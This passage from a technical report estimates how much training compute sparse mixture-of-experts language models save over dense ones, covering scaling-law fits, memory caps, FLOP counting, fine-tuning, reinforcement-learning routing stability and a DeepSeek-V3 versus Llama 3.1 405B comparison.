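Learning rates are an easy place to make such a mistake. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a rule for the best peak rate:

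learning rate = exp(8.39 − 0.81 ln N − 0.25 ln E)

Here N is the number of active parameters outside the embedding tables, and E is the number of experts. A model with 32 experts needs 0.42 times the learning rate of a dense model with the same active size. The team fitted the rule on models with 1 and 8 experts and checked it on models with 4 and 32. Without the term for experts, the predicted rate for 32 experts was clearly wrong. A study that picks one learning rate on dense models and also uses it for sparse ones will therefore understate the multiplier. Tian and colleagues also found that sparse models train better at somewhat lower rates. Li and colleagues used a rule with no separate term for sparsity, but it depends on total parameters, which rise with the number of experts.

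Estimates also depend on model shape. Li and colleagues searched for a good dense shape before making any comparison, and tried 20 shapes of sparse model with about 2.15 billion total and 0.37 billion active parameters. The sparse models' losses ranged from 1.674 to 1.699. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that range corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute.

Wan and colleagues ran the most extensive search for good sparse designs. Most earlier studies held the attention and dense layers fixed and varied only the experts. Wan and colleagues fixed the routing, with 8 of 288 experts active, and varied the rest of the design across more than 670 sparse models at six budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For each budget, they found the best compute per token, then the best numbers of active and total parameters for that compute, and finally the best width.

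Loss rose sharply as total parameters approached active ones, but was almost flat between 18 and 25 total parameters per active parameter. A developer can miss the optimum by a fair margin and raise loss by only 0.1%, equivalent to roughly 2% of compute. Earlier sparse designs that fell well outside the flat region would have made the multiplier look too small. Wan and colleagues trained no dense models, so their law improves estimates for sparse models but doesn't give a multiplier.

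### Caps on memory and total parameters

The multipliers above assume that a sparse model can be as large as it likes. Ludziejewski and colleagues also asked which number of experts is best when the finished model has to fit on given hardware, with two bytes per weight and room to hold a context of 16,000 tokens:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
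| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Idle experts take up memory that could hold more active parameters. With 10²² FLOP of training compute, the best model with 32 experts has 12 billion active parameters and roughly 270 billion in total, which take over 500 GB. A 24 GB card can hold a 32-expert model with only about 0.6 billion active parameters. Using all 10²² FLOP would mean training that model on 2.7 trillion tokens, by which point more text does little for so small a model. With 4 experts, the card can hold about 3 billion active parameters, and the same compute covers about 550 billion tokens, which is a better balance between model size and training data.

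The joint law predicts losses on the 24 GB card of 2.172 for the dense model, 2.165 with 4 experts and 2.190 with 32. The memory cap therefore shrinks the multiplier from 3.5 to about 1.1. A larger training budget has the same effect as a smaller card, because the best active size grows until even a dense model fills the memory.

Under a memory cap, sparse models can still achieve lower loss than dense ones when the compute budget is small relative to the available memory. The team trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters using equal FLOP, and the models with 2 and 4 experts had lower loss than the dense one. They also needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOP per token, respectively.

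Li and colleagues, at Fudan University and StepFun, set a similar cap on total parameters. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, and measured their loss in bits per character on separate validation text. The next table compares dense models with sparse ones at the best activation ratio, 20%.

| Total parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Dense | Sparse, 20% active | Dense with more compute |
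|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 billion | 0.94 × 10²¹ | 0.4921 | 0.4857 | 0.4808 (1.75 times) |
| 6.5 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4736 | 0.4543 | 0.4594 (1.9 times) |

If dense models improve steadily with the logarithm of compute, the sparse model's lead corresponds to a multiplier of 1.4 at the smaller size and 2.4 at the larger. The 2.4 is an extrapolation, since the sparse model beat even the dense model with 1.9 times the compute. It may also be a little high, because the dense models could use extra compute only by training longer, and a developer who could also enlarge them would have gained more from it.

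The activation ratio can push the multiplier below 1. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, the sparsest, with 8.7% of its parameters active, had a multiplier of 0.5048, meaning it did about as well as a dense model trained with half the compute. Without a cap, Wan and colleagues found that the best designs had 4% to 6% of their parameters active.

The sparse models also trained on more text for the same FLOP. At 6.5 billion parameters, the dense model trained on 68 billion tokens and the best sparse one on 316 billion. To equalize the data, Li and colleagues trained the sparse model on only 68 billion tokens, repeated about 4.7 times and shuffled after each pass. The score worsened from 0.4543 to 0.4590, which still beat the dense model but lowered the multiplier from 2.4 to 1.9. Two passes over 158 billion tokens scored 0.4549, almost as good as fresh text. These results fit Jha and colleagues'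 finding that sparse models start to degrade at about four repetitions.

### Extrapolation and the exponents

Extrapolation can raise or lower the estimated multiplier, as the older Warsaw fit's sensitivity to tiny changes in its exponents showed. The joint law has the same weakness over shorter extrapolations. Its largest run with 32 experts used about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the multiplier of 3.5 at 10²² FLOP is an extrapolation to some 300 times more compute.

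Theory offers some help in choosing between a constant multiplier and a growing one. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* treats training as learning a smooth function from n examples that lie near a d-dimensional surface, and bounds the error by three terms:

error ≲ N^(−2s/d) + N/n + R/n

N is the number of active parameters, and s measures how smooth the function is. The first term is the error from a model that is too small, and the second is the error from too little data. Dense models have the same two terms, and routing adds the third, where R is proportional to k × log(eM/k) for k active experts out of M. If compute C is proportional to N × n and the routing term is small, the best possible bound falls as C^(−s/(s+d)) for both kinds of model. We expect a roughly constant multiplier because the exponent is the same.

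The bound provides weaker support than it appears to because it is a worst-case guarantee, and two models with the same guarantee can still improve at different rates in practice. In the paper's small experiments, raising M from 16 to 64 with k = 4 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37, even though the routing term in the bound grew.

The fitted laws mostly agree, however. The joint law's combined exponents are 0.094 for dense models and 0.098 with 32 experts, even though its separate exponents for size and text differ a good deal. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures* that the same power-law form describes both kinds of model, with lower test loss for sparse models at equal compute. The steep growth in Tian and colleagues' law is the exception.

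### Which operations and parameters to count

Counting only the forward pass divides both budgets by three, so it changes the budget attached to a multiplier but not the multiplier itself.

The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token biases the multiplier in favour of sparse models, because the attention compute that it leaves out is a larger share of the total in a model that uses few parameters per token. Li and colleagues' tables include this compute for a context of 2,048 tokens. In their comparison at 2 billion parameters, the rule undercounts the dense model by about 10% and the sparse one by about 18%, which would inflate a multiplier by 9%. At 6.5 billion parameters with 11% active, it would inflate the multiplier by 18%. Ignoring the router's compute also favours sparse models. Ludziejewski and colleagues judged this compute negligible with at most 32 full-sized experts, but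 it matters with hundreds of small ones.

Formulas based on parameters don't include the operations that recomputation can add. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and a developer short of memory can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP to the usual 6, or 33%. The Nvidia technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a selective version that adds less than 5%. Sparse models store more weights for the same arithmetic, so they are more likely to need recomputation. If they use it more, counting the operations the hardware performs would give a lower multiplier than counting from the model's design.

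Confusing total with active parameters causes a much larger error. In Krajewski and colleagues' law, N is the total number of parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes it in the text as the number of active parameters, although a table on the same page lists the law under a separate heading from those that use active parameters. Treating N as the active count would lower the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP from about 21 to 0.5.

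### FLOP and training time

Each FLOP takes more running time on average in a sparse model. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a sparse one. The rest of the time goes to work that adds few or no FLOP. If matrix multiplication ran equally fast in both models, DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 1.4 times as much total time per FLOP. A multiplier of 7 in FLOP would then be about 5 in machine time, and a multiplier of 1.7 would be about 1.2.

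Estimates of the multiplier disagree partly because experts are small. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 multiplies matrices for about 128 tokens at a time, but a GPU needs thousands to run at full speed. Sorting tokens by expert and routing them also takes about 9% of a layer's time, even after optimisation.

Communication between GPUs can take up much of a sparse model's training time. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every layer. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, this can take up to 60% of training time if nobody optimises it. Faster transfer methods reduce this to 30–40%, and running the transfers alongside other calculations cuts the visible delay to under 5%. However, running them in parallel reserves part of each GPU for communication, which makes matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. The time needed to perform a given number of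 FLOP therefore depends heavily on engineering, and a developer with poor software could lose most of a modest multiplier.

Du and colleagues, at Apple, compared sparse and dense models given the same total training time. They set that time by measuring a training step for dense models with 6.4, 12.6 and 29.6 billion parameters and allowing each dense model 20 tokens per parameter. Turning a dense model into a sparse one with the same backbone usually lengthened a step by less than 20%. Many of their sparse models had smaller backbones, however, and in four of the five main sparse models a step took 11% to 48% longer per active parameter than in the dense model, while in the fifth it took 14% less time.

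In the middle group, a sparse model with 5.3 billion active parameters beat the dense one by 3.4 points on a set of English tasks and by 4.7 points on MMLU, so its multiplier in training time was above 1. The largest group was close to a tie, with the sparse model 0.5 points ahead on the English tasks, 1.3 ahead on MMLU and 2.0 behind on GSM8K. Du and colleagues describe this sparse model as 3.55 times as fast, but that figure is for one training step. They used the time saved to train it for more steps, so 3.55 is not its compute multiplier.

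Li and colleagues included dense models trained with nearly twice the compute, partly to allow for the lower efficiency of sparse training. The best sparse model did worse than this stricter baseline at 2 billion parameters and better at 7 billion.

### The estimates by setting

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026), from Meta, extended the joint law to models that run some of their layers several times. On 14 benchmarks, its sparse models could beat dense ones with three times as many active parameters, which is a compute multiplier of about 3 if both kinds train on the same amount of text.

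In the table, a "fitted" figure is read from a curve within or close to the range of the runs, and an "extrapolated" figure lies well outside that range. The compute listed is for the sparse model.

| Study | Setting | Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 130 billion tokens for every model, 64 full-sized experts | 8 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 | Fitted |
| Clark and colleagues | The same, with ten times the active parameters | 8 × 10²¹ | 2.1 | Extrapolated |
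| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Best split for each model, 8 full-sized experts | 10²⁰ | 1.7 | Fitted |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Best split for each model, 32 full-sized experts | 10²² | 3.5 | Extrapolated |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Model must fit in 24 GB, 4 experts | 10²² | about 1.1 | Extrapolated |
| Krajewski and colleagues | One learning rate, 64 full-sized experts | 10²⁰ | about 11 | Fitted |
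| Krajewski and colleagues | The same, with experts an eighth as large | 10²⁰ | about 21 | Fitted |
| Krajewski and colleagues | The same, with the best expert size | 10²⁵ | 32 (published as over 40) | Extrapolated |
| *Every FLOP Counts* | 4 of 64 experts active | up to 3 × 10²⁰ | about 3 | Fitted |
| Tian and colleagues | 3.1% of small experts active, one trillion tokens for both models | 5 × 10²¹ | about 7 | Direct comparison |
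| Li and colleagues | Equal total parameters (2.15 billion), tuned dense baseline | 9 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 | Interpolated between dense runs |
| Li and colleagues | Equal total parameters (6.5 billion), more text for the sparse model | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.4 | Extrapolated slightly |
| Li and colleagues | The same, with equal text | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.9 | Direct comparison |
| Chen and colleagues | Active parameters needed for equal benchmark scores | not stated | about 3 | Direct comparison |
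| Du and colleagues | Equal training time | not stated | about 1 or higher, in time | Direct comparison |

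## Whether the advantage survives fine-tuning

Nearly all the multipliers so far describe base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers then fine-tune a base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. If a sparse model learns less from fine-tuning than a dense one does, it could lose some or all of the lead it had on loss.

Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta found in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) that sparse models were much more compute-efficient than dense ones on every measure except fine-tuning, where they did worse. Later work attributes much of that failure to how the team fine-tuned the models, but also suggests that part of the advantage on loss disappears even when fine-tuning goes well.

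### One set of models, several multipliers

The team trained six dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and four sparse models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion total parameters. Each sparse model had the same width and depth as a dense one, but had 512 experts in every other feed-forward layer and ran two of them on each token. Each expert was as large as the layer it replaced, so running two doubled that layer's compute, and each sparse model used 19% to 30% more training compute than its dense counterpart. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens.

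To calculate the compute multiplier, which they call the speedup factor, Artetxe and colleagues estimated how much compute each kind of model needs to reach a score t. They took the two models with scores just below and just above t and interpolated between them on a logarithmic scale:

c(t) = exp(log c_lo + r × (log c_hi − log c_lo)), with r = (t − t_lo) / (t_hi − t_lo)

For example, the sparse model with 52 billion total parameters used 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and had a perplexity of 9.58 on held-out text from its training sources. The dense models on either side had perplexities of 9.82 with 17.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and 8.97 with 32.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Here r is 0.28, so a dense model would need about 20.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the sparse one, and the multiplier is about 16.

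Applying the same method to the team's published scores gives the multipliers below. "Above" means the sparse model beat the largest dense model.

| Sparse model, total parameters | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Text like the training data | The Pile (22 other kinds of text) | Six zero-shot tasks | Three few-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 0.43 | 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 52 billion | 1.30 | 16 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
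| 207 billion | 4.53 | above 7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 trillion | 22.3 | above 1.5 | above 1.5 | above 1.5 | 0.9 |

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the same three tasks tested zero-shot, meaning with no solved examples in the prompt, the largest sparse model has a multiplier of 1.4. But adding examples also helped the sparse model less, raising its score by 2.3 points compared with 3.6 for its dense counterpart.

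The multiplier for a single sparse model ranges from 2 to 16 depending on the measure. Sparse models did best on text resembling their training data. On The Pile's mathematics problems, the trillion-parameter model had a perplexity of 7.63, while a dense model trained with 23% less compute had 7.66, which gives a multiplier of about 0.8. Some of the largest gains were on Wikipedia, which was also in the training corpus, so part of those gains may have come from the extra parameters making it easier to memorise pages.

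The multipliers shrink as the models grow, except on text like the training data. The team trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Clark and colleagues did, so the decline may partly reflect too little text for the largest models. The trillion-parameter model had 0.27 tokens per total parameter. Because the corpus held only 112 billion tokens, every model also made about 2.7 passes over it.

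Sparse training was also slower per FLOP. Artetxe and colleagues measured about 115 trillion FLOP per second on each GPU for sparse models and 160 trillion for dense ones, so a multiplier measured in machine time would be about 30% lower than one measured in FLOP.

### The fine-tuning exception

Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models on eight tasks, updating all the weights. They left out the trillion-parameter model and the two largest dense ones because of the cost. The next table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the 207-billion-parameter sparse model with that of its 1.3-billion-parameter dense twin and that of the smallest dense model, which used less than a twelfth of the sparse model's training compute.

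| Task | Dense 1.3B, zero-shot | Dense 1.3B, fine-tuned | Sparse 207B, zero-shot | Sparse 207B, fine-tuned | Dense 125M, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 76.8 | 93.8 | 78.1 | 80.9 | 87.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 49.4 | 67.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 58.7 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 77.5 | 73.2 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 55.3 | 84.1 | 52.6 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
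| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.6 | 94.8 | 50.9 | 90.3 | 92.9 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 58.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 42.2 | 50.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 74.6 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 68.2 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 58.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 50.4 | 65.7 |

After fine-tuning, the sparse model scored lower than its dense counterpart on all eight tasks. On HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, it scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, and its WinoGrande score fell to what guessing between two options would give. The dense model's PIQA score also fell, but by only 3 points.

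The paper says that where fine-tuning helped the sparse models, they approached the accuracy of their dense counterparts. This is accurate for BoolQ and SST-2 but overstated for StoryCloze, where the gap is 13 points, and OpenBookQA, where it is 16. On five of the eight tasks, the sparse model did worse than the 125-million-parameter dense model, so its compute multiplier was below 0.08. On BoolQ, its best task by this measure, the multiplier was about 0.4.

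The drop of 28 points on HellaSwag suggests that something went wrong in fine-tuning, since a model with a multiplier of 3 on The Pile is unlikely to have learned so little of use. The researchers had fine-tuned the sparse models exactly as they had the dense ones, with up to 100 passes over the training examples. They suggested that updating only the expert weights, or only the other weights, might work better, and left that to future work. They also warned that their settings, which closely followed those of GPT-3, a dense model, might not suit sparse models.

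### Overfitting, and which weights to update

Earlier in 2021, Fedus and colleagues had fine-tuned their Switch models with much better results. They expected sparse models to overfit, or memorise the fine-tuning examples without learning the general pattern, because sparse models have many more parameters than dense models with the same FLOP. To counter this, they raised dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, to 40% inside the experts and kept it at 10% elsewhere. This improved the score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, only slightly, from 84.7 to 85.2. Raising dropout to 30% throughout the network instead lowered the score to 83.9.

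Fedus and colleagues compared sparse Switch models with dense T5 models that used the same FLOP per token and the same amount of pretraining text. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, the smaller Switch model scored 79.5, compared with 75.1 for T5-Base and 82.7 for T5-Large, which used 3.4 times the compute. Interpolating as the Meta team did gives a multiplier of 2.0, and most of the other tasks give between 1.6 and 2.5. The Switch model outscored even T5-Large on TriviaQA, so the multiplier there is above 3.4, but it scored lower than T5-Base on the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions.

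The same models' pretraining losses imply a multiplier of about 5.5, so the Switch model kept less than half of its advantage on most tasks after fine-tuning, a transfer factor of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. This estimate is more informative than the Meta result because the sparse models used settings chosen to suit them.

The advantage on loss also carried over unevenly in the larger models. Switch-XXL has 395 billion total parameters and uses the same FLOP per token as T5-XXL, which has 11 billion. After half a million steps it had the lower pretraining loss, but it scored lower on SuperGLUE (87.5 against 89.3) and on SQuAD, a reading test (89.7 against 91.3). It beat T5-XXL by 2 to 5 points on three tests of factual recall. Switch-XXL had trained on only about half as much text, so even its lower scores don't imply a multiplier below 1. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters but about a seventh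 of the FLOP per token did worse still on SQuAD, at 87.7, despite a similar loss. Fedus and colleagues called the relationship between fine-tuning quality, FLOP per token and parameters poorly understood. The active-FLOP explanation that Nakamura and colleagues gave four years later fits these results well.

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* recommends scaling up by increasing FLOP per token rather than adding experts. The model that fine-tuned best among those it describes had only 128 experts but used as much compute per token as an 11-billion-parameter dense model.

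*ST-MoE* (2022) tested the overfitting explanation. The researchers pretrained a dense and a sparse model with equal FLOP on 500 billion tokens, then fine-tuned both on one task with 250 examples and another with 138,000. The sparse model learned the training examples faster on both tasks. On new examples, it scored below the dense model on the small task and several points above it on the large one, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

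They then tried updating only part of the sparse model:

- Updating everything except the expert layers worked about as well as updating all the weights.
- Updating only the ordinary feed-forward layers worked slightly better.
- Updating only the expert layers, which hold about 80% of the parameters, worked much worse.

The researchers attribute the last result to the updates reaching only a small part of the computation, because only a quarter of the feed-forward layers had experts and each token passed through at most two of them.

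The sparse model also did best with small batches and a high learning rate, while the dense model did best with nearly the opposite. The researchers warn that fine-tuning a sparse model with a dense model's best settings can hide everything the sparse model gained in pretraining. Artetxe and colleagues had used the same fine-tuning procedure for both.

With settings chosen separately for each model, the sparse model beat the dense one on 18 of 20 measures. It scored 87.4 against 85.1 on SuperGLUE and 81.7 against 75.4 on WinoGrande, where the Meta models had fallen to chance. The two exceptions were the smallest tasks, with 250 and 259 examples. The comparison included no larger dense model, so it shows that the multiplier is above 1 but not how large it is. In pretraining, the sparse design had matched a dense model three times as large.

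A developer who wants a small dense model can also keep part of the advantage through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Fedus and colleagues distilled a sparse model fine-tuned on SuperGLUE into T5-Base, whose score rose from 74.6 to 76.6, about 30% of the way to the sparse model's 81.3. Artetxe and colleagues found that a sparse teacher produced a slightly better student than a dense teacher that took 2.7 times as much compute to train.

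### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks phrased as instructions. It produces a general assistant, so it is closer than single-task training to how developers now prepare models. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* that sparse models gain more from instruction tuning than dense ones.

They gave T5 models and several kinds of sparse model the same instruction data, drawn from 1,836 tasks, for the same number of steps. The scores below are averages over four groups of tests: academic knowledge, BBH's varied reasoning tasks, mathematics and other reasoning problems, and question answering. The sparse models in the table use expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens instead of each token picking its experts. The last column gives values interpolated between the tuned dense models.

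| FLOP per token (billions) | Dense, before | Dense, after | Sparse, before | Sparse, after | Multiplier after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 26.3 | 28.7 | 18.1 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 18.5 | 40.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 25.7 | 42.0 | 17.3 | 46.4 | 2.6 |
| 3.6 | 25.9 | 48.0 | 19.4 | 49.4 | 1.7 |

The sparse models gained more points than the dense models at every size and ended ahead. At 1 billion FLOP per token, for example, the sparse model gained 29 points and the dense model gained 16.

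However, much of the sparse models' extra gain was catching up. Before tuning, both sparse and dense models were near the 25% that guessing gives on the academic test. On BBH, the sparse models scored almost zero when they had to answer directly, while the dense models scored around 28. BBH counts only exact matches, so the sparse models had probably not learned to answer in the expected form. Their lower starting point accounts for eight of the 13 points of extra gain at 1 billion FLOP per token. The final lead of 4 points is a better measure of what sparsity contributed, and it is equivalent to a factor of about 2.6 in compute.

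The multipliers in the table fall as the models grow. They are for FLOP per token, so they equal training-compute multipliers only if the dense and sparse models were pretrained on the same amount of text. The sparse models were also trained on a different corpus from the one normally used for T5, which could explain part of their lead.

The paper's most quoted comparison has the same problem with starting points. Instruction tuning raised the average score of a sparse model with 259 billion total parameters by 45.2 points, and that of PaLM-62B, a dense Google model, by 6.6. But PaLM started at 51.0 and the sparse model at 18.4. After tuning, the sparse model led 63.6 to 57.6 while using 35% of the FLOP per token. It was ahead on knowledge and reasoning but far behind on question answering, 63.9 to 85.3, although the paper's text describes a win on all four groups.

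The number and variety of tasks mattered. When Zhou and colleagues skipped instruction tuning and fine-tuned models on a single task, sparse models often did worse than dense ones with the same compute, which fits the overfitting account. Sparse models also improved more than dense ones as the researchers added instruction tasks. Freezing the expert layers, which did no harm in the ST-MoE experiments, lowered the average by about 1 point. The team attributes the drop to underfitting, which suggests that a sparse model can use its extra weights when it has 1,836 tasks to learn from.

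The tuning data was in English, and the sparse models did poorly in other languages. The largest scored 15.5% on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 18.2% for an untuned PaLM-62B. Zhou and colleagues suspect that tuning specialised the experts too narrowly.

### Reinforcement learning and changing routes

Since 2024, reinforcement learning has become the main way to improve a model's reasoning after pretraining. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To save compute, developers usually make several updates from one batch of answers, so the model being updated is no longer quite the model that wrote them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

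w = probability under the updated model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

The algorithm weights each token by its ratio and clips ratios far from 1, so that no single token can change the model too much.

A small update to a dense model usually changes these probabilities a little. In a sparse model, two experts may have nearly equal router scores, so a tiny change can swap one for the other and send the token through different weights. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sparse model with 48 layers. After one update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer had changed. The token ratios then fluctuated so much that training with GRPO did not converge properly.

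The Qwen team first used routing replay, which stores the experts that each token used when the model wrote the answer and makes the updated model use them again when computing the ratio. This restored convergence, but it takes extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn. The team then replaced the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (probability of the whole answer, new / old)^(1/number of tokens)

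The new algorithm, GSPO, gives each answer a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Suppose a change in expert routing doubles the probability of one token, and no others, in a 2,000-token answer that earned a high reward. GRPO would give that token a ratio of 2 and, with the team's settings, clip it to 1.27. GSPO would give the whole answer a ratio of 2^(1/2000), or about 1.00035, and weight every token equally. In the Qwen tests, GSPO trained stably without routing replay and beat GRPO on mathematics and programming at the same compute.

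*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes the stability to this averaging and predicts that it will hold even if a tenth of the tokens switch experts. But *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that extreme ratios can still dominate. Some caution is justified, because if one token in a 2,000-token answer became a million times less likely, the answer's ratio would move by 0.7%, well outside the clipping range of 0.03% to 0.04% that the Qwen team used.

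Routing can also change while the weights stay the same, because developers normally generate answers with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two round numbers differently. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same 2,048 mathematics answers through both. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The difference between the two sets of token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 2.4 times as large in the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B as in the dense Qwen3-8B.

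Their fix, rollout routing replay (R3), records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them during training. It halved the KL divergence, bringing it almost to the level of a dense model, and slowed training by about 3%. On mathematics problems, GRPO without R3 collapsed after 120 steps with a best average score of 48.8, while GSPO did not collapse and reached 66.8. Ma and colleagues report that R3 did better than GSPO.

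A later test suggests that mismatched routes don't always do harm. *Relax* (2026) tried R3 on the same Qwen model in two training systems. R3 reduced the mismatch by about 38% in both, but the reward rose along the same path with and without it. R3 added 32% to the time per step in one system and 1.9% in the other. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) nonetheless gives concern about changing routes as the reason for choosing GSPO.

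This work shows that reinforcement learning on sparse models needs extra engineering, and that developers have methods that work. It doesn't provide a compute multiplier, because Zheng et al. and Ma et al. compared algorithms on sparse models without training a dense model of equal pretraining compute the same way.

Nakamura and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't remove the decline in mathematics performance among models with too many experts. They trained models of differing sparsity with GRPO on the GSM8K training problems for 105 steps, sampling five answers per question. Training on problems from the MATH dataset gave the same pattern.

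The result is weaker than it looks. In models pretrained without GSM8K-related text, the pattern changed somewhat after reinforcement learning, and the team did not explain why. The runs were short and included no dense model. The team used the same learning rate for all models and chose it using only the widest ones.

### How much of the loss advantage is left

Sparse models probably keep part of their advantage after fine-tuning with examples. The Switch models' multiplier fell from about 5.5 on loss to about 2 on most tasks. The instruction-tuned models had multipliers of 1.7 to 3.9, but there is no matching figure for loss. Li and colleagues' comparison suggests a smaller reduction or none, since their sparse model's multiplier was about 2.4 on loss and still above 1.9 after fine-tuning.

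The advantage disappears when the fine-tuning set has only a few hundred examples, or when developers copy a dense model's settings. Large laboratories have plenty of data and tune for the architecture they use, so neither case is a good guide to the models they release. Someone adapting an open sparse model to a narrow task with little data could easily face both problems.

None of these studies shows the advantage growing. Zhou and colleagues' larger gains for sparse models come closest, but those models could barely answer in the required format before fine-tuning. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning would widen or narrow the advantage. A sparse model can sample more answers with the same compute, which should help, but unstable routing and fewer active parameters per token could hurt. Testing this would require a dense and a sparse base model with equal pretraining compute, each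 given the same reinforcement-learning budget and an algorithm tuned to it.

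## DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B compared per unit of training compute

The controlled comparisons of dense and sparse models stop at around 10²³ FLOP, well short of the largest training runs. Above that, the evidence comes from models built by different companies. The most cited pair is DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better on most tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. If sparsity were the only difference, the compute multiplier at this scale would be about 11 or higher.

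Both models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are useful only for comparing models of the same period. A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 with reinforcement learning, which scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition against V3's 39.2%. DeepSeek's later V4 model changes the attention layers again, as Raschka describes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*. *DeepSeek the start of the Chinese era of AI*, a newsletter article from TheWhiteBox, placed DeepSeek's 2026 model a few weeks behind the frontier, below GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The leading companies have since released stronger models.

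### The ratio of 11.5

DeepSeek reports in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest model. The usual rule then gives

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

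Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta states the same total for Llama. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, does the same calculation for V3 in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and rounds the result to 3 × 10²⁴. Counting only active parameters is standard, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) also does so in its table of open models' training budgets.

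Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 used very different amounts of training compute, so a third model helps the comparison. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model released in autumn 2024 and trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Model | Type | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
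| DeepSeek-V3 | Sparse | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Dense | 72 billion | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |

Counting attention more carefully lowers the ratios a little. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training on one token, in sequences of 4,096, takes 250 billion operations for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Multiplying by the token counts gives Llama 10.3 times V3's compute. The paper's figure for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is 394 billion, which is odd because the rule gives 432 billion before counting attention. With either number, Qwen2.5-72B used about twice V3's compute.

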